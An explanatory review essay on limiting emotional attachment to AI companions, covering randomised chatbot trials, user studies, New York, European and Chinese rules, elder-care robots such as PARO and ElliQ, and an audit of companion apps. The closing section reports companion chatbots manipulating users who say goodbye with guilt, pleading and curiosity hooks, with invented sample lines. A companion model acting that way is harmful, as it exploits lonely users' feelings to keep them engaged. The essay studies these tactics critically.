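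Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the children found the two chatbots similarly helpful is doubtful. The gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was wider than the gap in trust (0.31), though it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The plain chatbot was also rather stilted. In effect, Kim and colleagues compared the first and last rows of the table, so nobody yet knows how children would judge the rows in between. The children were also reading someone else's conversation, so the study cannot show how attached they would become after a month of their own conversations.

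Among the children with a clear view, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the plain one. Parents were more cautious, at 53% and 29%. Children who preferred the warm style had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. This correlation is unsurprising, since a child who gets little comfort at home has more reason to want it elsewhere. The children a limit is meant to protect may therefore miss the warmth most.

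### What the randomised trials found

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most informative trial so far in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied the intensity of a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviours, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

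A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, *v*, a direction in these numbers. Adding it makes relationship-seeking replies more probable, and subtracting it makes them less probable. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, they replaced the activations *A* with *A* + λ*v*, where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at −1 its replies were cold and formal, and at 1 they were the most relationship-seeking.

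In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person a model setting, a type of conversation (personal matters or British policy debates), and a model that either could or could not draw on earlier sessions. On 100-point scales, people with a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) reported about 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended than people with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). They also felt 10 points better understood, scored almost 3 points higher on reliance, and placed the model 14 points nearer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Because assignment was random, these differences are due to the model's behaviour rather than the kind of person who seeks out a warm chatbot.

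Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5, and people liked the model less at 1. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on this scale, fairly close to the peak. Newer models may score differently. A ban on only the most effusive behaviour might therefore move a product from 1 to 0.5 and make its users more attached. A limit meant to weaken attachment probably has to bring a chatbot well below the level that users like best.

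Over the month, people's enjoyment and attachment diverged. Relationship-seeking models began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, but the lead had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking models. For 23% of participants, this sadness grew while their liking for the model fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or one for every 11 when the conversations are also personal. These four-week trends in questionnaire answers are far from sufficient for a diagnosis.

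The warmer models brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health. They improved people's mood slightly more than the colder models did right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. Participants did not find them more helpful either. For the average adult in this trial, a limit on relationship-seeking would have reduced enjoyment somewhat without reducing measured wellbeing. However, Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, and a warm machine might help or harm a housebound widow more.

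Fang and colleagues' trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, also lasted four weeks. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but they did change the conversations. Empathetic replies made up 47% of the chatbot's messages in text but only 29% in the neutral voice.

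People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whatever their experimental condition. Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so this result does not show that chatbots make people lonely. People who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot longer.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues varied voice and topic, but did not directly vary how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They also had about half as many participants, so they could more easily have missed effects as small as the 6 points Kirk and colleagues found. The results agree on wellbeing, since neither trial found that a warmer manner improved it.

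In an exploratory analysis by Fang and colleagues, participants who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it at the end of the study. Those who thought it recognised their emotions and was concerned about them socialised slightly more with other people. Both associations are weak, and neither comes from random assignment. If an experiment confirmed them, they would support a rule that forbids a chatbot from saying "it hurts me to hear that" but permits "that sounds really painful".

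In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how talking to an AI affects whether people later choose an AI or a person for support. In two of their experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, and they knew which they had. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study, which probably used the data from Fang and colleagues' trial, preferences shifted from people toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

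The five-minute experiments measured preferences immediately afterwards, and the effect may not last. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one session with the model. A month later, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were no keener on AI companionship than the others. But after four weeks of daily use, the relationship-seeking models had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points.

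*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial with less worrying results. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Regular use alone is therefore poor evidence of an unhealthy bond.

Psychologists might object to calling any of this attachment. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, reserve the word for a tie in which someone seeks out a particular figure for safety when distressed and explores more confidently because that figure is there. Their stricter definition of a social bond requires at least that a person prefers one partner to an available alternative and that this partner measurably changes the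 person's emotional and bodily state. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, but did not offer them another chatbot to choose. Their results show that a chatbot's manner can change how much people say they will miss it, but it is unknown whether anyone in the trial was attached to it as a child is to a parent.

### What users' own accounts add

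Researchers have used Reddit posts to study people who have chosen a companion and kept it for years, because trials of paid volunteers cannot show what happens to such users. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven communities, used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between users and companions, and sorted these into ten roles. The companion was a friend in 36% of the interactions, a romantic partner in 31% and a coach in 13%.

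They then used the model to infer signs of behavioural addiction from what users had written. Long-term changes in a user's temperament appeared most often with soulmates (32% of interactions) and romantic partners (29%). Disruption to daily life, such as damage to work or relationships, was more common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%). If that pattern is real, a limit aimed only at romance would miss much of the harm.

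The evidence for this is weak. Agarwal and colleagues counted two signs of addiction in a user who sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work. The soulmate figures come from about 144 interactions. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that people with dramatic stories are more likely to post them. The analysis cannot separate the effect of a role from the reasons for choosing it, since someone whose life is already in disorder may look for a coach.

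Namvarpour and colleagues used a similar method to study younger users. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, filtered them for signs of attachment or overuse, and used a language model to pick out those that a teenager had probably written. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Because the posts were selected for attachment or overuse, the counts do not show how common these problems are, and the study is useful mainly for its detail. Users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and exam revision for the chatbot, and grieving for a character whose personality had changed in an update. They also described rehearsing a conversation with a chatbot before telling a crush how they felt. Many felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

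A longer study of active users had similar findings. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The statistical models correct for the many who dropped out but, as is common in such studies, cannot rule out that people who were losing touch with friends for other reasons kept using the chatbot to fill the gap.

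Only the trials show that a chatbot's manner affects how strongly people bond with it. The evidence that such bonds do lasting harm still consists of correlations and personal accounts.

### How the rules draw the line

The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), forbids outputs "suggesting" that a chatbot "experiences human emotions", so it covers hints as well as plain claims. In the party example, the rule would forbid "it hurts me to hear that" but allow "that sounds really painful". "I'm sorry" is harder to classify because it is a common courtesy but literally reports a feeling.

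The same clause applies to any "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. An app that lets a 15-year-old question a simulated Abraham Lincoln would seem to break it, unless the app qualified for an exemption. So would a talking dragon, but a robot character without feelings might be acceptable. The clause makes no exception for fiction that the user understands as fiction, even though few people would think the history lesson dangerous.

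A second clause bars a chatbot from "stating or implying" that it has a personal relationship, a professional relationship or "an authority figure role" with the user. This covers not only virtual girlfriends but also coaches and guardians, the roles in which Agarwal and colleagues found the most disruption to daily life. It may also cover a homework chatbot that introduces itself as "your maths tutor". The clause doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond if a lonely child writes "you're my best friend". Carrying on warmly could imply that she is right. A cautious operator would have the chatbot correct her, which is honest but could feel like a rejection.

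The clause on non-sentience prohibits features that are "deceptive as to minors" about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The definition requires only a capacity or tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so prosecutors would not have to find a child who was actually fooled. The clause also covers the chatbot's whole design as well as single statements, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this is sensible. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, people's belief that AI really is conscious rose by about 5 points in 100, whereas a single session had no detectable effect. Because this belief grows through daily conversation, a disclaimer on the first screen would do little to counter it.

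The first draft of New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), introduced on 27 January, would also have forbidden chatbots to use "personal pronouns including but not limited to" "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves. In the party example, the reply "Oh no, that sounds really painful. Do you want to tell me what happened?" makes no false claim, but it would have broken this rule because of the word "me". So would "I am a computer program" and "I don't have feelings", which are the plainest ways to tell a child the truth. The ban did have some logic, since "I" suggests that there is someone to refer to. The plain chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment avoided "I", but it differed in so many other ways that the result doesn't show the effect of pronouns alone. Legislators dropped the ban from the final bill and kept the clauses on emotions and relationships, which deal with what a chatbot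 claims to be.

The draft had also listed relationship roles, "such as romantic partner, friend, family member, coach or counselor". The final version replaced this list with general categories. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limits by giving its character an unlisted label such as "buddy", but operators have fewer examples to follow.

Regulators can quickly check whether an app complies with China's ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors by looking at the characters it offers. The ban does not cover friends, the most common role in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, so a 16-year-old can still lawfully have a virtual best friend if the operator does not induce dependence. Characters can also depart from their assigned roles. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample set up a character as a parent figure, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. An operator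 that removes girlfriend characters therefore still has to monitor what its other characters say.

The European proposal covers relationships simulated in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", so whether it applies depends on a simulation's likely effects. This avoids the problem of Abraham Lincoln, because a simulated relationship that makes nobody dependent is allowed. The proposal's scope depends partly on the meaning of "likely". If it means that a typical child would probably become dependent, Kirk and colleagues' figure of one additional case in 23 falls far short. If it means that some children predictably will, the same figure could meet that standard, since it implies more than 43,000 additional cases for every million users, assuming that children respond as the adults did. The word "dependencies" also needs a definition, because a regulator could measure hours of use,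 sadness at separation or neglected schoolwork, and each measure would give a different answer.

An operator could not rule out dependency with a quick test before launch. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, relationship-seeking models had their most favorable results in the first session, and signs of dependency took weeks to appear. New York's approach is cruder but easier to apply, because a tester can read a transcript and check whether the chatbot claimed to be in love.

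### Whether people would bond anyway

The main objection to all these rules is that people become attached even to machines that aren't presented as having feelings or offering a relationship, so a ban on the word "friend" may seem beside the point. People become attached to PARO, the robot seal, though it never tells them it loves them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month even with models set to avoid a relationship. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and many did so even with the coldest version.

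Defenders of the limits can reply that a limit only has to weaken the bond, and the trial partly supports them. Participants' average sadness was between 42 and 50 on the 100-point scale, so the 6-point difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models is roughly an eighth of the average. That is a modest change for one user, but for an operator with millions of users it could mean tens of thousands fewer people showing signs of dependency.

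On some measures, the topic of conversation had a larger effect than the model's relationship-seeking behaviour. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by almost 9 points, while relationship-seeking behaviour raised it by less than 3. But that behaviour had the larger effect on whether people felt understood and whether they saw the model as a friend. Limiting simulated feelings therefore seems better at correcting users' ideas of what the machine is than at preventing reliance on it.

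Of those who said goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings, so the coldest setting is not the safest either. Kirk and colleagues do not establish why, but people may have felt snubbed when the model did not return their courtesy. A chatbot for distressed users probably needs to stay polite and attentive while making no claims about itself, which roughly matches the fifth row of the table.

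Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a model partway through a conversation to change its manner, for instance to talk "like we're close friends". Models given only written instructions on how to behave shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while models under strong steering shifted by less than 0.25. An operator that only instructs its chatbot not to act as a friend should therefore expect it to comply when a lonely user asks it to act like one.

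## Companion robots in elder care and the charge of deception

Almost everyone in the chatbot trials knew they were talking to software. A care home resident with advanced dementia may stroke a robot seal without knowing it is a machine, and if someone tells her, she may soon forget. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years that giving her the seal wrongs her, even if she enjoys it.

### The argument

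The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early case against robot pets in *The march of the robot dogs*. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, applied similar reasoning to aged care. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A robot pet feels nothing for its owner.
2. Its whimpers and nuzzling lead her to believe that it is fond of her.
3. The comfort she gets depends on that belief.
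4. It is bad for her to hold such a false belief, even a pleasant one.
5. The people who designed the robot or gave it to her caused the belief, so they have wronged her.

Hardly anyone disputes that today's robot pets feel nothing. The claim that a pleasant false belief is bad for the person who holds it needs more support, and critics have offered several arguments. In his paper on robot dogs, Sparrow appeals to a weak duty that people owe themselves "to apprehend the world accurately", and condemns delight in a machine's affection as sentimentality. In the later *Robots in aged care*, he appeals to welfare, which he thinks includes more than happiness. He argues that old people also need respect and recognition, which a robot cannot give, so a resident could be cheerful all day and still be badly cared for.

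Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, and that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. The illusion that a robot thinks or feels can lead people to trust it too much and to use it for the care and companionship of vulnerable people. A son who sees his mother chatting happily to a robot might decide that she needs fewer visits. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest legislation and a way of assessing robots meant for sensitive uses.

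Dementia makes a person much more likely to believe that a robot seal is a real animal, and it makes telling her otherwise much less useful. More of the responsibility then falls on relatives and staff, who know what the seal is and chose to provide it. But dementia also undermines the argument that she has a duty to see the world accurately, since nobody can have a duty to do what she no longer can. For a person with advanced dementia, the objection to deception has to rest on her welfare or on actual harm.

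There are reports of such harm. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh describes cases in which a robotic pet's battery ran out and people thought it was dead. They apparently did not know it was a machine.

Sparrow and Sparrow also consider it unethical to substitute robots for genuine social interaction, an objection that applies even if no one is deceived. Sparrow's later paper predicts that the economics of aged care will encourage this substitution. A resident who knows that PARO is a robot still loses an hour of company if the home buys the seal and cuts a carer's shift. A rule on staffing could prevent that loss, but no design limit on the seal can.

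### Comfort, kind lies and dolls

The first reply to the charge of deception is that comfort may not require a false belief. People cry at films without thinking the actors have died, and a resident can find PARO soothing to hold while knowing it runs on a battery. The chatbot users who felt guilt or grief over companions they knew were artificial show that strong feelings do not depend on being fooled. If so, the charge fails for many capable adults, but it is harder to dismiss for someone who can no longer tell the pretence from reality.

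Other defenders accept the charge of deception but think it can serve the patient. When a woman of ninety asks for her mother, many carers ask what her mother was like instead of telling her, again, that her mother is dead. A robot seal that she takes for a pet may be a similar kindness. Medicine has become less comfortable with such reasoning. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) note in *Building a companion* that the American Medical Association adopted its code of ethics in 1847 but did not specify honesty as a duty to patients until the 1980s.

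A carer who tells a woman a kind lie can watch her face and change course if it upsets her, but a robot seal cannot detect whether its whimper has comforted her or convinced her that an animal is in pain. The analogy between the seal and a kind lie therefore better supports using the seal while a carer is present than leaving it on her bed overnight.

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, cite the view that attempts to prevent deception in dementia care need stronger evidence of possible harm. They also cite evidence that devices that respond emotionally may work better than those that do not, so a rule against simulated feeling could remove part of what helps. Requiring stronger evidence before restricting a device is reasonable for a motorized soft toy, but less so for a talking robot that could persuade its owner to act on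 a false belief.

Some people with dementia already find comfort in dolls, but PARO, a robotic seal, is more open to the charge of deception. Someone with a doll does the pretending herself, whereas PARO responds to its name and to being stroked, which gives her fresh evidence that it is alive. Dolls also raise the worry that staff who hand one to an adult are treating her as a child, and the same objection applies to PARO.

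Berlinger and colleagues point out that people often call dogs companions, so a companion does not have to be human. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only people can relieve loneliness, but it does not answer Sparrow's charge of deception, because a dog really is pleased to see its owner, so the owner is not deceived.

### What trials of PARO and talking robots found

The trial most directly relevant to the argument compared a working PARO with one with its robotic features disabled. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes with a working PARO three times a week for ten weeks, those in the second had the same sessions with the disabled seal, and those in the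 third received their usual care. Australia's public funder of medical research paid for the trial.

In video recordings, residents looked at the working seal more than at the disabled one, and talked to it more. Compared with usual care, the working seal gave them more pleasure and reduced their agitation. But it was not clearly better than the disabled seal for mood or agitation, and a standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the three groups.

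These results weaken the claim that comfort depends on a machine's simulated affection, since a soft object of the right size and weight seems to provide much of it. A home might therefore get much of the benefit from a plush toy, which also weakens the case for simulating affection. However, some residents may have mistaken the disabled seal for a sleeping animal and so been deceived by it too.

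*The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes a smaller randomised trial with 40 residents of a New Zealand care home. Over twelve weeks, loneliness fell among those who had sessions with PARO, compared with a control group. Residents touched and talked to the seal more than they did the home's dog. They also talked more to one another when PARO was in the room, the opposite of what one would expect if a robot pet replaced human company. Perhaps the unusual object gave them something to discuss.

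Berridge and colleagues cite a systematic review of 11 studies of robots that do not speak, mostly plush pets, used by older people with dementia. The reviewers thought these robots could improve quality of life, anxiety, loneliness and medication use, among other things, but rated the studies as low to moderate in quality. Ageing departments in 21 American states had nonetheless given more than 20,000 robot pets to lonely older people by the time of Berridge and colleagues' survey report.

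There is less evidence for talking robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults who lived alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Social isolation, loneliness and depression decreased in the robot group relative to the control group. In a pilot with LOVOT, a robot that people can cuddle, 15 single older adults also became less lonely, but there was no control group, so the researchers' attention could explain the change. Some users of Hyodol, another companion robot, had lower scores for loneliness and depression, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

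*Designing Ethical Social Robots* tested whether a robot's displays of emotion affect users' attachment to it. Seventeen residents of two retirement villages had eight sessions over four weeks with a robot that behaved emotively or neutrally, and most of them met both versions. The emotional displays did not appear to affect attachment, which stayed low to moderate. Kirk and colleagues' much larger chatbot trial found that a warmer manner increased attachment, and a study of 17 people could easily miss an effect of that size. The robot also gave lessons rather than companionship, and the study was about typical ageing, so it is weak evidence about how a person with dementia would respond to a robot in her room all day.

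Most of the published evaluation of ElliQ, a robot that several American states provide to older people, comes from organisations with a stake in it. New York's Office for the Aging piloted ElliQ in 2022 and later published a report on "two years of success". The Olympic Area Agency on Aging, which serves part of Washington State, published its own report on a pilot that began in 2024. A 2024 journal article on ElliQ and loneliness lists Dor Skuler, the chief executive of the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, and one of his employees among its authors. Public agencies do not profit from sales as Skuler does, but they have reason to show that they spent their money well. Washington State began paying for ElliQ in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Berlinger and colleagues acknowledge that there are still no long-term data sets on how older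 adults use AI tools.

### What older people say they want

Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 adults in June 2020, aged 25 to 88 with an average age of 64. They showed respondents pictures of two talking robots, one of them ElliQ, and asked whether such a companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely. They then asked how comfortable respondents would be if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human.

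| Response | Under 65 | 65 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A talking companion would probably or definitely not make me less lonely | 58% | 76% | 69% |
| I would be uncomfortable if my carer let me believe it was human | 64% | 73% | 69% |

The people closest to needing such a robot were the least enthusiastic about it. Almost half of those aged 65 and over were "very uncomfortable" with the deception. Women were less comfortable with it than men, and people confident with computers were more comfortable than others.

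Still, 31% of the whole sample would be somewhat or very comfortable with being deceived. A blanket ban or blanket permission would therefore override the wishes of either this minority or the majority. The respondents could still state a preference, so the obvious remedy is to ask people before they develop dementia.

People who reported memory problems were more likely to expect a benefit from the robot, with odds about 1.4 times as high both before and after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Adjustment made the estimate too imprecise to rule out chance. Berridge and colleagues treat this as the difference having disappeared, but the survey leaves open whether people with failing memories are keener on companion robots than others.

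These findings support only limited conclusions. The respondents had volunteered for online surveys, mostly through a hospital system in Oregon. About 95% were white, 42% had at least a master's degree, and only a fifth lived alone. Most had probably never used the kind of machine they were judging. The question also described a more complete deception than the usual one, because neither PARO nor ElliQ looks human.

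Responses were more mixed in interviews with people who had been introduced to a robot. The scoping review describes a study of a companion robot built on a language model, with 17 older people in London and 8 patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. They valued the possibility of companionship but complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation and privacy. They also feared that the robot might replace human contact. This fear is close to Sparrow and Sparrow's objection to replacing people, and honesty about the robot's nature would not relieve it.

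### ElliQ's published rules

Intuition Robotics has published a code of ethics for ElliQ that is meant to allow a bond between user and robot but limit it. Skuler drafted the first principles in 2016, before the robot existed, and has written that his team asked what kind of AI they would trust to live with their own parents. Berlinger and colleagues reprint the current version in full, with a commentary. Two of the seven authors, Skuler and the product lead Gili Ilan, work for the company, as the article discloses. A medical research foundation paid for the work through a grant to three of the other authors.

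The code's rule on honesty forbids ElliQ to misrepresent itself as a human being or deceive users about its nature. The robot looks like a desk lamp and has no face. According to Berlinger and colleagues, it reminds users that it is a robot, especially when it detects confusion. These measures guard well against users mistaking the machine for a person, but less clearly against their believing that it is fond of them, which is what the philosophers' argument is about. A robot can truthfully say that it is a robot and still ask about a user's day in a voice that suggests it has been thinking about them.

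Under the principle "Human Connection First", ElliQ creates opportunities for its user to talk to other people, such as by suggesting a phone call to a relative. It also limits its own "overtures for interaction" each day, but the published code gives no number, so outsiders cannot check whether the limit is three or thirty. The code also does not limit how long a user can talk once she has started. Berlinger and colleagues go further than the code they are analysing and recommend that companion robots limit the time people spend with them.

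The company also promises never to exploit the relationship "to upsell products and services". This addresses one of the worries behind the British principles of 2010, that a manufacturer might charge an attached owner for a robot's supposed needs. But the company still benefits from the bond, because a customer who is fond of ElliQ is less likely to cancel her subscription.

Other rules protect the user from the people around her, and these may be the most valuable rules in the code for an old person whose children want to know everything. ElliQ shares personal data only with the user's specific permission, and the developers discussed whether a relative who pays for the robot should have any claim to what it records. When a relative suggests a health goal, ElliQ must get the user's agreement before encouraging her to pursue it. It should also avoid mentioning her medication when a guest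 is in the room.

Much of this depends on the user understanding and remembering what the robot tells her. Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ for isolated people who live alone, not as a dementia therapy like PARO. If a user's memory fails three years after she gets the robot, the reminders will stop working as intended, because she may forget each one within the hour or be upset to learn again that her friend is a machine.

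The code is the company's own promise, which it can revise. The company added the principle on users' wellbeing only in 2026, and the document that describes ElliQ's character in detail remains internal. Berlinger and colleagues studied these texts but did not test the robot's conversations, so their article describes the company's intentions without establishing how reliably ElliQ follows them.

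### What the Potsdam citizens asked for

Universität Potsdam's *Erklärung Potsdamer Bürgerinnen und Bürger zur Robotik in der Altenpflege* (2024), a citizens' declaration on robots in the care of older people, addresses the same problem. The organisers wrote to 3,500 randomly chosen residents of Potsdam, received 62 replies and selected 25 people, of whom 21 finished. Over three weekends, these 21 questioned experts, encountered four robots including PARO, and drafted 20 demands. Each demand needed a two-thirds majority, and all 20 passed, 11 of them unanimously. Germany's health ministry funded the project and was to receive the declaration for use in ethical guidelines.

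The section on authentic relationships begins with the fear that people with dementia, or those unfamiliar with current technology, might mistake a robot for a person or another living being. It calls for preventing such misunderstandings as far as possible, and suggests doing so partly through defined limits on the topics a robot may discuss. Suicide is given as an example of a topic that could be off limits. This suggestion is not among the numbered demands. It is also puzzling, because a robot that refuses to discuss suicide could still pass for a person.

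The formal demand is that carers use a human-like robot only under supervision if there is a danger that someone will not recognise it as a robot. If the person agreed to robots in an advance directive, a carer may use one despite the risk of deception, but only after making a professional judgement that it has no negative effects on the person. The supervision rule mentions only human-like robots, although the citizens also worried about robots that people take for animals. Read literally, the rule would cover a humanoid but not PARO.

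On the other design limits, the declaration asks for very little:

- It sets no limit on forming bonds. Its demands that robots support human care and never replace it apply to how homes use them, and leave the robot's affectionate behaviour alone.
- It sets no limit on adapting to a person's interests. The closest demand is that self-learning robots must always remain controllable.
- It does not mention influence on people's opinions.

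The citizens put more weight on consent. They want people to be able to record which uses of robots they accept or refuse in a legally secure form, such as a living will. They say that anyone who refuses must still receive good care. They could not agree whether carers should need active consent or could proceed unless someone had objected, and they called for a public debate.

An advance directive would respect both the majority in the American survey who disliked the idea of being deceived and the minority who did not mind. But it can bind a person to a wish she no longer has. Suppose a retired engineer writes at 68 that he wants no mechanical pets, and at 84 he looks delighted whenever another resident's PARO comes near. The declaration lets carers veto a robot that someone has agreed to if it harms her, but it does not provide for someone who refused a robot and now seems to want one.

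The organisers chose participants with a range of ages and experience of care, but fewer than 2% of the people they wrote to had replied, so the result is best read as the considered view of a small, interested group. Still, after hearing from experts and meeting the robots, these people were more concerned with who decides and who supervises than with how affectionate a robot may be.

### What China dropped from its draft

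China proposed a limit on social bonds specifically for older people but did not adopt it. The draft of its Interim Measures, published on 27 December 2025, would have forbidden operators to simulate an older user's relatives or "persons with specific relationships to them", according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final text, translated by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), keeps such a ban only for minors. A company may now lawfully offer an 80-year-old widow a simulated husband, as long as the company does not induce dependence or break the other general rules.

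| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated relatives | Banned for older users | Banned for minors only |
| Contacts at registration | Guardian and emergency contact for minors and older users | Guardian or emergency contact for every user |
| Danger to life or property | Notify an older user's emergency contact and offer psychological or emergency help | Intervene and notify the guardian or emergency contact of any user |
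| Other duties to older users | Help them to set an emergency contact | Give guidance and risk warnings, and answer questions and requests for help |

The lost ban addressed the most plausible case of harmful deception. Berridge and colleagues describe a feature Amazon demonstrated for its voice assistant Alexa that can recreate a person's voice from audio clips, even if that person has died. A woman with dementia who hears her dead husband's voice every evening is unlikely to work out what is speaking. She might also hand over money or agree to a treatment because she believes he asked her to.

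The ban would also have stopped a mentally capable widower from knowingly choosing to hear his wife's voice again. Its reference to people with "specific relationships" was vague enough to include an old friend or neighbour, perhaps even an invented one. Exempting informed adults would have been a narrower change than dropping the ban.

In other respects, the final text protects more people. It extends the emergency contact to adults of every age. It also requires operators to intervene when any user faces or has suffered a serious financial loss, a useful safeguard against fraud. The safety assessments that operators submit must cover their protections for older users.

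The draft required a human operator to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm. The final text drops this requirement for all users, and instead requires suitable help and a call to the user's contact. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the takeover requirement logistically complicated, and cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger's sudden appearance in a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse. A takeover could be especially confusing for an old person who believes she has been talking to a friend.

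Both versions encourage companies to provide companionship for older people. They also require operators to respond when a user shows extreme emotions or signs of excessive dependence, but neither sets stricter limits for users with dementia. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), published in a Chinese law journal, criticises the final text for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and proposes also considering a person's mental condition. This could protect a 58-year-old with early dementia without treating every healthy 80-year-old as easily fooled. It would be most practical in care homes, where staff already know the diagnosis and can see how a resident responds to the robot.

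## Limits on emotional pressure to stay, return or spend

People who have grown fond of a companion often try not to hurt it, even when they know it cannot be hurt. An operator can profit from this when a user wants to log off, cut down or stop paying, by having the companion plead, sulk or hint that it was about to tell them something. Such replies give the user no good reason to stay, so they count as manipulation.

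### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues did the main research on the tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye, which HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) summarises. In 2025 they audited six apps. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said an ordinary goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

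PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes manipulatively, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The researchers' overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish; with it, the figure is 31%. The tactics appeared within minutes of a first conversation. The operators may have changed their apps since the study.

The table gives an invented example of each tactic and shows how common the tactic was among the manipulative replies, some of which used more than one. It also shows the average number of messages people sent after encountering the tactic in a later experiment. After a polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 messages.

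| Tactic | Invented example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the exit as too early | "Already? You've barely sat down." | 34% | 0.98 |
| Signalling neglect or distress | "The evenings are so long without you." | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Hang on, you never told me why." | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something missed | "Fine. I'd noticed something about you, but it can wait." | 16% | 3.60 |
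| Claiming to hold the user back | "I'm standing in the doorway. Not yet." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | "So what did your sister say?" | 3% | Not tested |

In that experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then sent a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a polite reply or one of the first five tactics, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the polite reply and 98 seconds after the hint. The averages for the other four tactics were between 42 and 63 seconds.

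The finding that manipulation raised engagement up to 14 times sounds more dramatic than an extra 82 seconds. The multiple is so high because hardly anyone wrote anything after the chatbot said a polite goodbye. Still, one sentence was enough to delay paid strangers who had no tie to the chatbot.

### Why people stayed

Participants also rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt. Curiosity explained why the hint worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because people sent a short retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

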